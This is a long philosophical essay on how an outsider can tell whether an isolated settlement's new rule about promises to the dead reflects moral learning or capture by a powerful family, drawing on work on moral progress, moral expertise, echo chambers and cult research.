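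The philosopher Nicholas Smyth uses this finding to defend the values themselves. He argues that nobody would expect poverty, ignorance and isolation to advance mathematics or science, so it would be odd if they were good conditions for moral knowledge. Blunden points out that the argument depends on this comparison with science. Perhaps people learn some moral truths only by being poor, or by living closely with a few others. The settlers could well say that living closely together taught them such truths. Smyth's argument would also count against every closed group, because such groups by definition have little contact with others. It may justify some initial doubt about them, but it can't help an outsider distinguish one closed group from another.

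The link with threat is more useful, at least for some changes. Suppose the settlers' letter had said that nobody owes honesty to strangers, and had come after two failed harvests and a raid. Fear would then explain the new view without any moral insight. If there had been no raid, but the landowning family kept warning of one, the outsider should suspect capture. The actual letter is harder to assess this way, since a rule about the dead neither includes nor excludes strangers.

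Later in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell list other conditions that make judgements of progress more reliable. People should have good factual information, hear from all sides, guard against predictable biases, and know how their norms have changed before and what the alternatives are. An outsider could check for this historical knowledge by asking a twenty-year-old settler what her grandparents believed about promises to the dead and why people changed their minds. If the rule grew out of a misunderstood line in the funeral service, she may not know that it ever changed. A good answer is weaker evidence than no answer, because she might have learned a false history at school.

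### Repairing an error

Michele Moody-Adams holds that people make progress in their moral beliefs when they understand more fully the moral concepts they already have. For example, people who had applied the idea of equality only to men came to see that it covered women too. In *Making Space for Justice*, she looks for such advances in social movements, from abolitionism to Black Lives Matter, and treats these movements as sources of moral inquiry as well as political action.

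Buchanan and Powell think Moody-Adams's account covers only some moral progress. "Sexual harassment", for instance, was a new concept, and it gave victims a way to describe what had happened to them. They also object that she offers no way to tell a deeper understanding of an old concept from a new concept. This is a serious problem for an outsider, who can't tell whether the settlers now understand promising better or use the word for something else. How they handle hard cases might be a partial sign. For example, is a daughter still bound by a promise to her father if he would gladly have released her had he known that her children would go hungry? Settlers who understand promising better than before should be able to discuss that question instead of just repeating a memorised rule, as people who had only learned the rule probably would.

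The philosopher Charles Taylor makes the idea of improvement more definite in *Explanation and Practical Reason*. He argues that we can sometimes show that moving from one view to another is an improvement, even when the two sides share no standard for judging each view separately. In his main example, from physics, followers of Aristotle held that nothing moves without a mover, so they struggled to explain why a cannonball keeps going after it leaves the barrel. Galileo's successors could explain both the cannonball's motion and why the Aristotelians had got stuck. Nobody can give an equally good account of a move from the later physics back to Aristotle's as an improvement.

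Taylor thinks the move from one view to another is sometimes plainly a correction in itself, because it removes a contradiction, clears up a confusion or takes account of something relevant that people had ignored. For example, Joe isn't sure whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and has vaguely assumed that nobody can do both. When he sees that people can, he realises that he does love her. He trusts his new view because he knows what was wrong with the old one. Taylor claims only that the new view is better than the old one, and a third might be better still.

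In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI. They want AI systems and institutions to represent human values with more structure than a preference ranking or a list of slogans. Their proposals include accepting a new value only if it demonstrably improves on an old one, for instance by addressing an error or omission in it. They hope these richer models of values would help distinguish real reconsideration from drift, outside pressure and manipulation.

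They cite a method called Moral Graph Elicitation, which draws partly on Taylor. A language model interviews people about what they would attend to in a difficult choice, such as how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Participants then judge whether someone who moved from one value to another in that situation would become wiser. An algorithm uses a graph of these comparisons to pick out the values that the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is good evidence that people accept the method, but it doesn't show that their judgements of wisdom were correct. If every participant had gone to the landowning family's school, they might all judge the family's rule wiser than what came before, and the graph would then rank it as wiser.

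Suppose an outsider asks the settlers what was wrong with their old view. They reply that their founders thought a promise lapsed at death because nobody was left to complain, but also thought it wrong to break a promise to a sailor who would never return or hear of it. The sailor couldn't complain either, they say, so the lack of anyone to complain can't be what ends a promise.

This is a real repair, because the founders' reason was a bad one, but it doesn't establish the new rule. Someone could keep the old rule and give a better reason for it, such as that the sailor still exists and the dead man doesn't. Also, Taylor's argument from physics worked because no one could tell a good repair story in reverse, whereas a settler who moved to the city could tell one here, in which she used to mistake grief for obligation and then learned to tell them apart.

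Manipulators can supply repair stories too. Another of Taylor's examples is Pete, who screams at his parents and feels cheated of his rights. His parents describe his feelings this way to a social worker. Later he accepts their description, decides that as the eldest he had confusedly expected special treatment, and behaves better. Taylor presents this as moral growth, and it may be, but a boy whose family had worn him down would also end up describing himself in their words.

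An outsider can learn something from when a problem was first recorded. The flight of cannonballs puzzled Aristotelians long before anyone proposed inertia. If old letters show settlers worrying about the sailor years before anyone proposed the new rule, the problem was probably real and the rule may have been an attempt to solve it. If the problem first appears in the family's schoolbooks, along with its solution, it seems more likely that the family raised the problem to promote the solution. A change that came about through drift may not have been a response to any earlier problem.

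A group that has learned something can still fail this test. Taylor notes that an old view's confusions often become visible only from the new one. Honest settlers might therefore have no early record of those confusions, or might point to an error that the outsider can't recognize as one.

### The widening circle

Many people would try a simpler test and ask whether the group now cares about more beings than it used to. Peter Singer made this idea famous as the "expanding circle", a phrase he took from the historian William Lecky. The idea fits the end of slavery, votes for women and the better treatment of animals.

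Buchanan and Powell give counterexamples in both directions. People who believe a carved object has a will, and sacrifice real interests to it, have widened their circle by mistake. Wider concern can also weaken people's commitments to those close to them more than it should. A society can improve by narrowing its circle, as when it stops giving moral standing to sacred artefacts at the expense of people. Much progress doesn't affect the circle. People stopped condemning loans at interest and premarital sex, and began to condemn duelling, without changing their minds about who matters.

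The settlers have widened their moral circle about as far as anyone could by including the dead. The test gives the same result whether this is like recognising the interests of animals or like worshipping the carving. Meanwhile, the rule harms living children, whose mother can't sell a field. Buchanan and Powell think that wrongly excluding a being often does more harm than wrongly including one. That is a reason for caution before dismissing the settlers' view, but it doesn't make the view more likely to be true.

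Sauer's *Moral Teleology* also treats the expanding circle as only one of many kinds of progress, and often as a by-product of more basic gains. One of his explanations is that moral concern widens as societies grow. A settlement of 200 people that admits no newcomers lacks that pressure, so it could make much progress without widening its circle.

When a group widens its moral concern, who loses by the change is probably more informative than the change itself. The landowning family loses nothing by showing concern for the dead, and that concern secures its title. If the family had argued for a rule that took away its own fields, as some Quakers pressed fellow members to give up their slaves, self-interest would explain the change much less well.

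### Whose standards?

All of these criteria can be criticized for reflecting the morality of the people who propose them. For example, the philosopher Dale Jamieson lists the abolition of war, more liberty and respect for animals among the things progress must include. A warrior society would do badly by that standard, and Jamieson admits that the charge of ethnocentrism is hard to answer. Anderson and Kitcher try to avoid this problem by judging processes, but the idea that everyone affected should have a say is also a moral idea with a history, and a monastery that expects insight to come from silence and obedience would reject it.

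Comparing the settlement with an ideal society wouldn't help, because of a dilemma that Buchanan and Powell borrow from the philosopher Gerald Gaus. If the ideal is close to the society we know, it probably shares that society's blind spots, but if it is very different, we know too little about it to be confident that it would be good.

Moral realists, who believe in moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, can answer that where a standard came from doesn't matter if it is correct. Singer thinks that reasoning can free people from custom and bias and lead them to give equal consideration to everyone's interests. Nagel thinks that people in any period could in principle have seen that absolute domination is wrong, even if other moral truths became accessible only after certain historical developments. Albersmeier (2022) observes in *The Concept of Moral Progress* that realists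 often cite moral progress to support their position but seldom spell the argument out, with Huemer an exception. Even if realists are right and there is a true answer about promises to the dead, the outsider still wouldn't know whether the settlers had found it. Buchanan and Powell make the same point about realism in general, arguing that we have little reason to think we can now discern all the moral facts.

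Sauer defends judgements of moral progress without relying on moral realism. He sees no reason to think these judgements are especially unreliable, and he doesn't think we need to know where history is heading to recognise an improvement. He also argues that cultures have always agreed on basic values much more than people suppose. If so, realists have little convergence to explain by moral truth, because there was little disagreement to begin with. His claim also bears on the charge of parochialism, because a criterion based on values everyone shares wouldn't belong to one culture.

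Blunden cites some support for shared values. Oliver Curry and colleagues find that norms of family care, reciprocity, fairness and property are very widespread, and Shalom Schwartz and colleagues find the same for values that include benevolence and respect for tradition. But people agree less on more specific questions. In a 2020 survey, 94% of Swedes said that society should accept homosexuality, compared with 7% of Nigerians. The dispute over the lower field shows how people who share values can still disagree. The daughter who wants to sell appeals to the care of her children, and her neighbours appeal to tradition and fair dealing, though everyone involved holds all of these values.

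Blunden describes a strategy from the philosopher Dan Lowe, which is to identify the conditions that produced changes almost everyone counts as progress, such as the abolition of slavery, and then give more credence to disputed views that arose in similar conditions. The outsider and the settlers could do this together if they agree about slavery, and neither side would have to change its view about the dead. Blunden warns that the strategy is only a sketch. Slavery ended in large societies in constant contact with one another, and the conditions that ended it may not help 200 isolated people think well.

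## Can outsiders recognise good moral judges without following their reasons?

When people trust someone, they often rely on that person's judgement even if they can't follow the reasons for it. Patients who know no pharmacology take the pills a good doctor prescribes. The outsider could likewise ask whether the settlers are the kind of people who get moral questions right.

Some people do seem to be better moral judges than others. Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, thinks that we all know someone who is more reliable than we are in some area of morality, and sees nothing wrong with taking that person's word. In one example, a poor cousin is coming to town for a job interview, and the host can't tell whether generosity requires paying for a hotel. Gina, a friend whom the host knows as a model of generosity, says it doesn't, and the host accepts her answer. But Sreenivasan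 stipulates that the host knows this about Gina, while an outsider with a letter from 200 strangers would have to find out whether they are reliable moral judges.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice with no opinion worth relying on can choose between two experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. In the settlement's case, the rival expert might be a lawyer in the nearest town who is just as sure that promises lapse at death.

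Arguments can help even a novice who cannot assess them. If the lawyer can answer everything the settlers say, and they can never answer the lawyer, that is some evidence that the lawyer knows more. Goldman warns against giving much weight to quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can produce them too. The settlers sent no arguments, so the outsider would have to arrange a debate. This would be worthwhile, but thirty years of reciting a rule also makes people fluent in defending it, so an objection they had never heard would test them better than a familiar one.

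Agreement needs more care. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Hearing from the followers adds nothing to hearing from the guru, even though they are right exactly as often as he is. Goldman shows this with likelihood ratios. If a founder and a pupil both accept a rule, the ratio for their combined testimony is

P(founder accepts | rule true) / P(founder accepts | rule false) × P(pupil agrees | rule true) / P(pupil agrees | rule false)

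where both of the pupil's probabilities assume that the founder has accepted the rule. Suppose the founder would accept a true rule with probability 0.6 and a false one with probability 0.3, which gives a ratio of 2. A pupil who goes along with the founder 80% of the time, whether the rule is true or false, contributes 0.8/0.8, or 1, so the combined ratio is still 2. A pupil who would go along with a true rule 80% of the time but with a false one only 40% of the time doubles it to 4. She needn't have discovered the rule by herself. She might have listened to the founder's reasons, looked for objections he had missed, and found that they failed.

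The outsider wants to know whether pupils rejected the founder's mistakes more often than his sound teachings. Records might show that they rejected some of what he taught, but the outsider couldn't tell which teachings were mistakes without already knowing the right answers. The outsider can therefore only partly rely on agreement within the settlement. Agreement from a separate settlement could be stronger evidence, if the two didn't start with the same errors.

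Third-party appraisals mostly fail to identify good moral judges. Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and beliefs that the examiners consider basic. A certificate from the settlement's school would mainly show that the landowning family approved of someone. Philosophers elsewhere could assess the settlers, but they don't know the settlers' reasons either. Former settlers know at least some of those reasons, but they may have left because they hated the rule, which could bias their appraisals.

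Evidence about interests remains the most usable kind, because an outsider can collect it without understanding the dispute. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The settlement's land registers provide this kind of evidence, but it only identifies people to distrust. A settler with nothing to gain may still be a poor judge, and Goldman adds that novices struggle to detect a bias that a whole field shares.

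Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Ordinary people today can only guess whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to look up and see. If an astronomer has often been right about such predictions, a novice can tell that she has a method without understanding it. No event will ever show in this way whether the settlers or the town lawyer is right about the dead.

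### The credentials problem

The philosopher Michael Cholbi argues that this difficulty makes moral experts useless to the people who need them. He calls it the credentials problem. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, discusses the argument at length, and its steps are roughly these:

1. A moral expert is someone who very reliably gives correct moral advice.
2. To recognise such a person, you have to be able to tell that their advice is correct, or at least that their reasons are good.
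3. Telling good moral advice or reasons from bad takes moral expertise. There is no test that anyone can read, as a driver who knows nothing about engines can see that the mechanic has got the car to start.
4. Non-experts therefore can't recognise moral experts.
5. Moral experts can recognise each other, but they don't need each other's advice.
6. So nobody who needs a moral expert's advice is able to identify one.

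Cholbi doesn't deny that moral experts exist. In a later paper, *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (Cholbi 2018), he argues that their expertise consists at least partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory. That wouldn't help the outsider much, because they could ask which theory the settlers hold but not check whether it was correct.

Nguyen rejects step 5. Hardly anyone is a complete moral novice, and even experts make mistakes, so most people who want moral advice have some ability to judge it. For example, a man who grew up with little experience of racial discrimination knows that his jokes sometimes hurt people. He asks his friend Jed, who is sensible about all the moral matters they both understand, about an idea for a Halloween costume. Jed says the costume is insensitive. The man still can't see why, but he trusts Jed and chooses another costume.

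If the settlers showed good sense about debts, quarrels and the care of children, an outsider could trust them about the dead for the same reason. This resembles Vavova's case of Ann, whose disagreement about abortion carries weight because she is sensible about everything else. The inference works only if good judgement in one part of morality is a sign of good judgement in another. Jones and Schroeter (2012) hold in *Moral expertise* that moral expertise typically has several strands and is limited to particular domains. If they are right, the settlers' fairness in trade is weaker evidence of good judgement about promises to the dead than it first appears, although their treatment of other promises might still be informative.

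Nguyen also explains how we can come to regard someone as a better judge than ourselves. One of his examples is a student whose adviser keeps challenging the student's considered views with new arguments. The student usually ends up agreeing and finds the earlier views naive. Since the better arguments nearly always come from the adviser, the student has reason to think the adviser is more expert. An outsider could learn the same about the settlers, but only by spending time with them and following at least some of their reasoning.

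### Is an independent check too much to ask?

Anyone can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the next day's weather. The philosopher Sarah McGrath points out that ethics has no such independent check, and no equivalent of the eye exam that shows whose vision is faulty. *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (McGrath 2011) raises a related problem for moral realists. According to Sreenivasan, McGrath starts from the observation that simply deferring to someone else about morality seems off-putting, which is hard to explain if moral facts are like other facts.

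Nguyen explains that McGrath's demand is stronger than Cholbi's. Cholbi asks whether one person could find a moral expert for their own use, whereas McGrath wants a check that both sides of a dispute would accept. Nguyen thinks such a check is impossible while people seriously disagree about morality, because they will also disagree about who judges it well. Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce (2024), in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, note that people have treated gurus, elders, priests, philosophers, charismatic leaders and shamans as moral experts. The settlers and the town lawyer are unlikely to agree on an arbitrator, but an outsider who only wants to make up their own mind doesn't need one.

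Paulina Sliwa replies that we can't independently check our own moral judgement either, so if the lack of a check were a reason to distrust the settlers, it would also be a reason for the outsider to distrust their own opinion. This seems right, and it means the outsider can't dismiss the settlers merely because nobody can certify them. But the reply applies just as well to a settlement that the landowning family has captured, so it doesn't help the outsider tell the two kinds of settlement apart.

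Julia Driver suggests that we can identify a moral expert as we identify an expert on art, by how convincing we find their explanations. A good critic points out something in a painting, and you see it for yourself. The outsider could ask the settlers about other cases, such as whether a promise made under threat is binding, and see whether their answers bring out something the outsider had missed. But convincing people is also a manipulator's main skill. Even with an honest speaker, what convinces you depends on how good your own judgement is.

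A more ambitious reply is that people can check moral advice independently by looking at what happens to those who follow it. Suppose an old settler advises a man who cheated his brother over a horse to confess to him. A year later the brothers are friends again, and nothing else important has changed in their lives. Elementary moral reasoning is enough to see that the advice was probably good. If the settler's advice turns out well in case after case, the best explanation may be that she knows something about right and wrong. Her neighbours can reach this conclusion even though they couldn't have worked out the advice themselves.

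This is a good reply to Cholbi, because it shows that step 3 demands too much. You can need help with a hard question and still be able to recognise a good outcome. For a closed group, though, it has some serious limits:

- The people who can see the outcomes are the settlers. An outsider would have to live there for some time or rely on their reports.
- A good life and a moral one can come apart. Someone who takes advice to betray a friend may prosper.
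- In a captured settlement, people who follow the family's advice may do well because the family rewards them for it. The outsider would have to rule this out before crediting the advice.
- The rule about the dead is meant to benefit people who can't report whether it did. The outsider can see how it affects the living, but those effects were never the main point in dispute.

### Does thirty years of thinking help?

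The settlers have at least spent a long time on the question, and Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, gives a reason to count this in their favour. Before an important moral decision, such as whether to become a vegetarian, people often collect facts, compare similar cases, look for their own biases and talk to people they respect. They do this because they expect to judge better afterwards. Lohmar argues that moral philosophers have the same advantages over the average person, along with training in logic and knowledge of moral theories, and are therefore more reliable about morality.

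Philosophers seem to share this confidence. Bina and colleagues cite a survey of more than four thousand philosophers in almost a hundred countries, in which nearly half credited members of their own profession with both better analytical skills and better knowledge of what is right in particular cases.

Lohmar argues that people become more reliable when they spend time on a question, read what others have written and revise their views under criticism. He accepts that philosophers may suffer from confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, but expects debate with other philosophers to offset it. If time and discussion were enough, the settlers should know more about promises to the dead than a lawyer who has considered the matter for an afternoon. But they have had only each other to argue with, and they may have stopped disagreeing long ago.

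Practice may also do little good without feedback. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, apply to morality the standard finding that people who can't find out whether they were right can't correct themselves and are unlikely to become highly skilled. Andow (2015), in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, argues that philosophers do get enough feedback on the quality of their intuitions. Even if he is right, a closed group will miss whatever feedback comes from people who see things differently. Long reflection therefore counts for something, but how much depends on how often someone in the settlement told the others they were wrong.

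### Cognitive islands

Nguyen calls a field a *cognitive island* if only people who are already skilled in it can tell who else is skilled. The field must be *subtle*, meaning it offers no test whose result an unskilled person can read, and *isolated*, meaning no field with such a test depends on it. Particle physics is subtle, since most people can't tell a good paper from nonsense, but it isn't isolated, because nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see that reactors work. Nguyen thinks morality and art are among the most likely cognitive islands. An immoral person won't recognise good moral advice as good, and no other field seems to need correct moral conclusions to work.

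People on an island have to choose their guides using the same judgement the guides are supposed to improve. Suppose a settler named Martin thinks strictness shows how seriously someone takes morality, and that he would release people from their promises in four out of ten hard cases, where a good judge would release them in five.

1. Martin is unsure about one of the cases and looks for someone wiser. Anna would release people in five cases and Ruth in three. Ruth seems to him the more serious of the two, so he asks her.
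2. Ruth mentions a consideration that he had overlooked. It strikes him as important, and he comes round to her view. He would now release people in three cases.
3. Looking back, he thinks his old view was lax and that Ruth saw further than he did. He trusts strict people more than before.
4. Ruth now has little left to teach him. When another hard case comes up, he turns to Simon, who would release people in only two.

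After a few more rounds, Martin releases nobody. Yet he has behaved as a conscientious person should, admitting his doubts, taking advice and changing his mind when someone showed him something new. If he had thought that wise people pay attention to circumstances, he might have gone to Anna, and the same habits would have improved his judgement.

Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. People are at risk if they rely on experts to check their views, use their own abilities to evaluate those experts, and have no independent way of noticing failure. It can form without a manipulator or lazy followers, unlike the more familiar kind, in which leaders teach people to distrust outside sources. Several people like Martin may also find each other and grow more confident together.

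Earnest effort alone could in this way lead a whole settlement to forget the circumstances in which promises lapse. That its members often sought advice and revised their opinions is therefore only weak evidence of moral learning. An outsider looking for a trustworthy former settler to consult faces the same problem, since someone who already finds the rule absurd will tend to find its critics perceptive.

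One possible remedy is to listen to everybody instead of choosing whom to trust. Nguyen discusses computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which agents are influenced by all the others, without filtering them for reliability. The agents did well only in models where confident agents were more often right. Otherwise, the most entrenched beliefs spread. This remedy therefore looks unpromising in a settlement where everyone is certain, since confidence there doesn't distinguish reliable people from unreliable ones.

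### Right about harvests, right about the dead?

Nguyen allows that isolation comes in degrees, and morality has some connection with matters outsiders can check. The settlers must have made thousands of claims about harvests, sick animals and the safety of wells. If they have usually been right, is that evidence that they are also right about the dead?

A good forecasting record is some evidence of good moral judgement, because the two require some of the same abilities. Bina and colleagues describe a list by Schaefer and Savulescu of six capacities that a reliable moral judge needs: logical competence, understanding moral concepts, knowing the relevant facts, openness to revision, understanding other people's situations, and avoiding bias. None of these assumes a particular moral theory. A settlement that has forecast its harvests well for thirty years can clearly weigh evidence and admit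 mistakes, at least about harvests. If fear of the family had made people unable to think or speak honestly about anything, the harvests would probably have suffered too.

But a good forecast doesn't confirm any moral view, because nobody uses moral truths to forecast a harvest. A working reactor, by contrast, is evidence for particle physics because engineers use particle physics to build it. The settlers also have different incentives in the two areas. They go hungry if they misjudge a harvest, but a mistake about the dead may do them no harm that they notice. A landowning family that has captured the settlement still has good reason to encourage clear thinking about wheat, because it wants the crop to grow.

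Factual errors are more informative when a moral conclusion depends on them. Schaefer and Savulescu give the example of someone who argues that a senator should be punished because he takes bribes. The argument fails if he doesn't take bribes, whatever one thinks about punishment, but if he does, the listener still has to decide whether bribe-takers deserve to be punished.

The outsider should therefore ask about facts that are closely related to the rule and that its supporters might prefer not to know. For example, the outsider could ask how many families have fallen into debt because they couldn't sell a field, and check the answer against the settlement's accounts. Suppose a reflective settlement has a 0.9 probability of answering correctly and a captured one has a 0.5 probability, and that the outsider starts with a 20% chance of capture, as before. A wrong answer raises that chance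 to 56%, while a right answer lowers it only to 12%. If both kinds of settlement forecast the harvest equally well, a good forecast leaves it at 20%. These figures are also invented, but they show why the outsider could learn more about capture from one awkward question about debts than from thirty years of harvest forecasts.

An outsider could test some of the other capacities similarly. Schaefer and Savulescu say that the wording of a question shouldn't affect a person's opinion, and that people shouldn't hold themselves to different standards from others. The outsider could describe the same broken promise in two ways to different settlers, or compare how the settlement treated a member of the landowning family and a poor tenant who each sold an inherited field. Inconsistent answers would count against the settlers more than consistent ones would count in their favour, since a well-drilled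 doctrine also produces consistent answers. The settlers could also answer every factual question correctly, apply their rule to rich and poor alike, and still be wrong about the rule. The town lawyer could accept all their figures and still believe that a promise ends with the person who received it.

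## Which features of a group's organisation point to capture?

An outsider who can't tell whether the settlers are good moral judges can still study how they run the settlement. A visitor doesn't need a view on promises to the dead to find out who talks to outsiders and what happens to people who leave. Writers on cults have proposed many such signs of capture, mostly by studying groups they already considered abusive. It is harder to find signs that strict but honest groups lack.

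### Not hearing outsiders, and not believing them

*Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (Nguyen, 2018) distinguishes two ways a group can be cut off from outside opinion. In an *epistemic bubble*, members don't hear some relevant voices, perhaps by accident. In an *echo chamber*, members may hear those voices but have learned to treat outsiders as dishonest or unreliable, and they place unusual trust in each other. To belong, they must also share certain core beliefs, including the reasons for distrusting outsiders.

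A settlement with no visitors for thirty years is almost certainly a bubble. Someone has to visit to find out whether it is also an echo chamber. Nguyen thinks that hearing the missing arguments can burst a bubble but leaves an echo chamber intact or strengthens it. The town lawyer could therefore argue to the settlers that promises lapse at death. If some settlers say they had never thought of that, they were probably in a bubble. If they reply that lawyers always say such things because they profit when fields change hands, an echo chamber is more likely.

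The philosopher Endre Begby uses the term *evidential preemption* for telling followers in advance what outsiders will say. Nguyen imagines a cult leader who teaches that ghosts from Mars control everyone outside the group and will make them deny it. When outsiders do deny it, the followers hear what they expected, so the denial doesn't trouble them and the leader appears to have made a successful prediction.

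Suppose a settler thinks outsiders would object to the rule about the dead with probability 0.8 if the rule is false and 0.2 if it is true. An objection is then four times as likely if the rule is false, so hearing one should lower her confidence in it. Her teachers now tell her that outsiders will object either way, because they want the land. If she believes this, both probabilities become 0.8, and objections no longer affect her confidence in the rule. Her trust in her teachers shouldn't rise either, because outsiders would also have objected if the teachers were wrong. But this is easy to overlook, and a settler who does will count every objection as further evidence that her teachers are right.

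Nguyen has found some version of this mechanism in every plausible real echo chamber. An outsider could look for it in the settlement's lessons. If teachers say only that townspeople are thieves, and don't explain why townspeople think the dead can't be wronged, they are preparing pupils to ignore townspeople rather than argue with them.

If people must agree to belong, their agreement loses much of its value as evidence. Nguyen compares this to choosing your advisers because they believe in the Paleo diet and then being impressed that they all recommend it. If the settlers expelled everyone who sold an inherited field, their present unanimity partly reflects the expulsions.

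### Distrust that is deserved

Some groups are right to distrust almost everyone. Nguyen notes that an opponent of the Nazis in Germany during their rise would have done well to believe that most people were corrupt and wanted to undermine the truth. The philosopher Heather Battaly argues that closed-mindedness can be a virtue in such surroundings, where being open to what people say mostly leads to error. Nguyen gives a more ordinary example in *Am I in an echo chamber?* (2018), a Cardiff University blog post: medical researchers ignore most people who have theories about health, since they would otherwise have no time for anything else.

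Systematic distrust is therefore too broad a sign of capture. Nguyen thinks the test should be why members distrust people. Members of an echo chamber dismiss outsiders for being outsiders, while a healthy community tries to dismiss people for being unreliable. Members of an echo chamber will struggle to apply this test to themselves, because they have usually been taught that the outside world is full of liars.

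An outsider is better placed than the settlers to test whether their distrust depends on how reliable people are. The town lawyer knows whether he has been trying to get hold of the lower field, and court records might show whether townspeople have swindled settlers before. An outsider can also see whether the distrust is selective. People hiding from a police state need to know which neighbours are safe, so they have good reason to trust someone who has proved it. If nothing an outsider did could earn a settler's trust, the settlers aren't responding to reliability.

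This works less well for moral disputes, because each side may treat the other's opinion as proof of bad judgement. Nguyen admits to discounting, on every social and moral topic, the views of anyone who supports therapy to change people's sexual orientation. The settlers might feel the same about anyone who would sell a dead father's field.

### Lifton's eight features

The psychiatrist Robert Lifton produced the best-known list of organisational marks in 1961. He had studied "thought reform", the Chinese Communist programme for re-educating prisoners and intellectuals, through forty people who had experienced it, and he described eleven of them in detail. He found eight features of what he called ideological totalism:

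- Milieu control: leaders control what members hear, read and say to each other.
- Mystical manipulation: leaders stage events that seem spontaneous or providential.
- The demand for purity: members must strive for a perfection that nobody reaches.
- The cult of confession: members must keep admitting their faults.
- Sacred science: nobody may question the doctrine, which leaders present as both holy and proved.
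- Loading the language: members use stock phrases that end discussion.
- Doctrine over person: if a member's experience conflicts with the doctrine, the member must be mistaken.
- The dispensing of existence: leaders decide who deserves to exist, or to be saved.

A visitor could look for most of these features. But Lifton's sample was small and came from state-backed programmes, so it can't show how often the same features occur in groups that treat their members well. The sociologist James Richardson, a critic of brainwashing theories, adds that the early research mostly found temporary changes in behaviour, not lasting changes of belief, and that Lifton later rejected the use of his ideas in lawsuits against cults. Another sociologist, Thomas Robbins, thinks Lifton's model probably fits any authoritarian and dogmatic sect. Janja Lalich, a sociologist who spent years in a political cult,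 opens her own list of features, in the Parliament of Victoria's *Characteristics Associated with Cultic Groups*, with a warning not to treat it as a "cult scale".

Of Lifton's eight features, doctrine over person is probably the most useful for judging a moral change, because it concerns whether experience could correct the rule. The settlers will welcome the man who broke his word to his dead mother and couldn't live with it, since his story supports them. Their response to a daughter who sold her father's field and felt no guilt would be more informative. They might ask her why, or tell her that she must feel guilty deep down.

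### Asking former members

Psychologists have tried to turn such lists into measurements. For *The Group Psychological Abuse Scale*, Chambers, Langone and colleagues (1994) had 308 former members of 101 groups rate how well each of 112 statements described their group, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then used factor analysis, which finds sets of answers that tend to rise and fall together, and kept 28 statements in four sets, which they named compliance, exploitation, mind control and anxious dependency.

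Answers within each set of questions are fairly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1) between 0.70 and 0.81. This doesn't establish that the scale measures abuse, since someone who left in anger might give a harsh answer to every question. Studies also differ on whether the questions form four sets. *gpa modifications and development*, from the International Cultic Studies Association (ICSA), reports that the answers of 138 English-speaking former members supported all four, but *Psychometric properties of the Spanish version of the Group Psychological Abuse Scale* found only three in the answers of 61 former members.

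Chambers and colleagues found most of their respondents through networks of former members and organisations that warn people about cults. One of the researchers, Michael Langone, worked for such an organisation, the American Family Foundation. The average score of 110.7 was well above the scale's midpoint of 84, which is unsurprising in a sample of people the researchers describe as victims. Chambers and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may not represent former members in general, and call for studies of current members and ordinary groups.

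Some of the statements also require respondents to make a judgement rather than report an observation. Two of the seven on mind control concern whether the group used "mind control" or "coercive persuasion", and anyone who has come to think of their past in those terms will agree with them. A visitor could check other statements, such as whether sick members get medical help and whether members must consult leaders before making decisions.

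A small comparison gives some evidence of validity. Former members of the Cincinnati Church of Christ, which many people call a cult, gave their group much higher scores on all four sets than former members of a mainstream Christian student group gave theirs. Since everyone in the comparison had left, leaving can't by itself explain the difference. *Group Psychological Abuse Perpetration* (Saldaña, Antelo and Rodríguez-Carballeira, 2023) presents a newer scale developed with a larger sample of 946 victims and 534 former members who were not victims, but all of these respondents had also left their groups.

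Critics argue that former members have a motive to say they were manipulated, because it excuses them for joining, and that some learned this explanation from the people who persuaded them to leave. When surveyed, 61 former members of the Church Universal and Triumphant recalled that the group had not seemed abusive before they joined, but they now rated it as more abusive. The group may have hidden its practices, or the members may have reinterpreted them.

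*Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology* (Kent and Lindquist, 2019) defends former members' testimony. It cites a study of 105 former members and 176 believers from new religious communities, in which the former members' answers were as consistent as the believers'. Consistent answers can be wrong, but the result gives no reason to trust believers more. An outsider would do best to ask both sides about particular events, such as what happened on the day someone asked to sell a field, and compare their accounts.

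### A theory that observations could refute

The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki, who wrote that study, has tried to make brainwashing a testable idea. His theory, which Zablocki (2005) reprints and defends, concerns how groups keep members, not how they recruit them. He assumes that people join voluntarily, attracted by a leader and a vision. Some members then go through three phases: they shed their old convictions and ties, learn to take their beliefs from the group, and finally feel reborn as new people. Throughout, they confess repeatedly, and others alternate between attacking them and treating them kindly.

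Zablocki expects this to produce a *deployable agent*, someone who goes on obeying when nobody is watching. He also expects a rise in *exit costs*, which are what the member feels they would lose by leaving, even if nothing physically stops them. He measures exit costs by the smallest bribe that would get the person to leave. If a woman would leave for $10,000 one year but would want $100,000 the next, her exit costs have risen. Emotional and spiritual costs are harder to express in money, but he thinks questionnaires could measure them, as they already measure prejudice and self-esteem.

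| Zablocki's prediction | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The process occurs only in groups with totalist features like Lifton's | A group without those features puts members through it |
| Members become readier to adopt whatever the leader believes | Those who went through it are no more credulous than those who didn't |
| Exit costs rise | The same people would leave as cheaply afterwards as before |
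| Obedience outlasts the process | Members obey only while it is going on |
| The group needs less surveillance, and saves more on it than the process costs | Leaders watch members as closely as before, or the process costs more than it saves |

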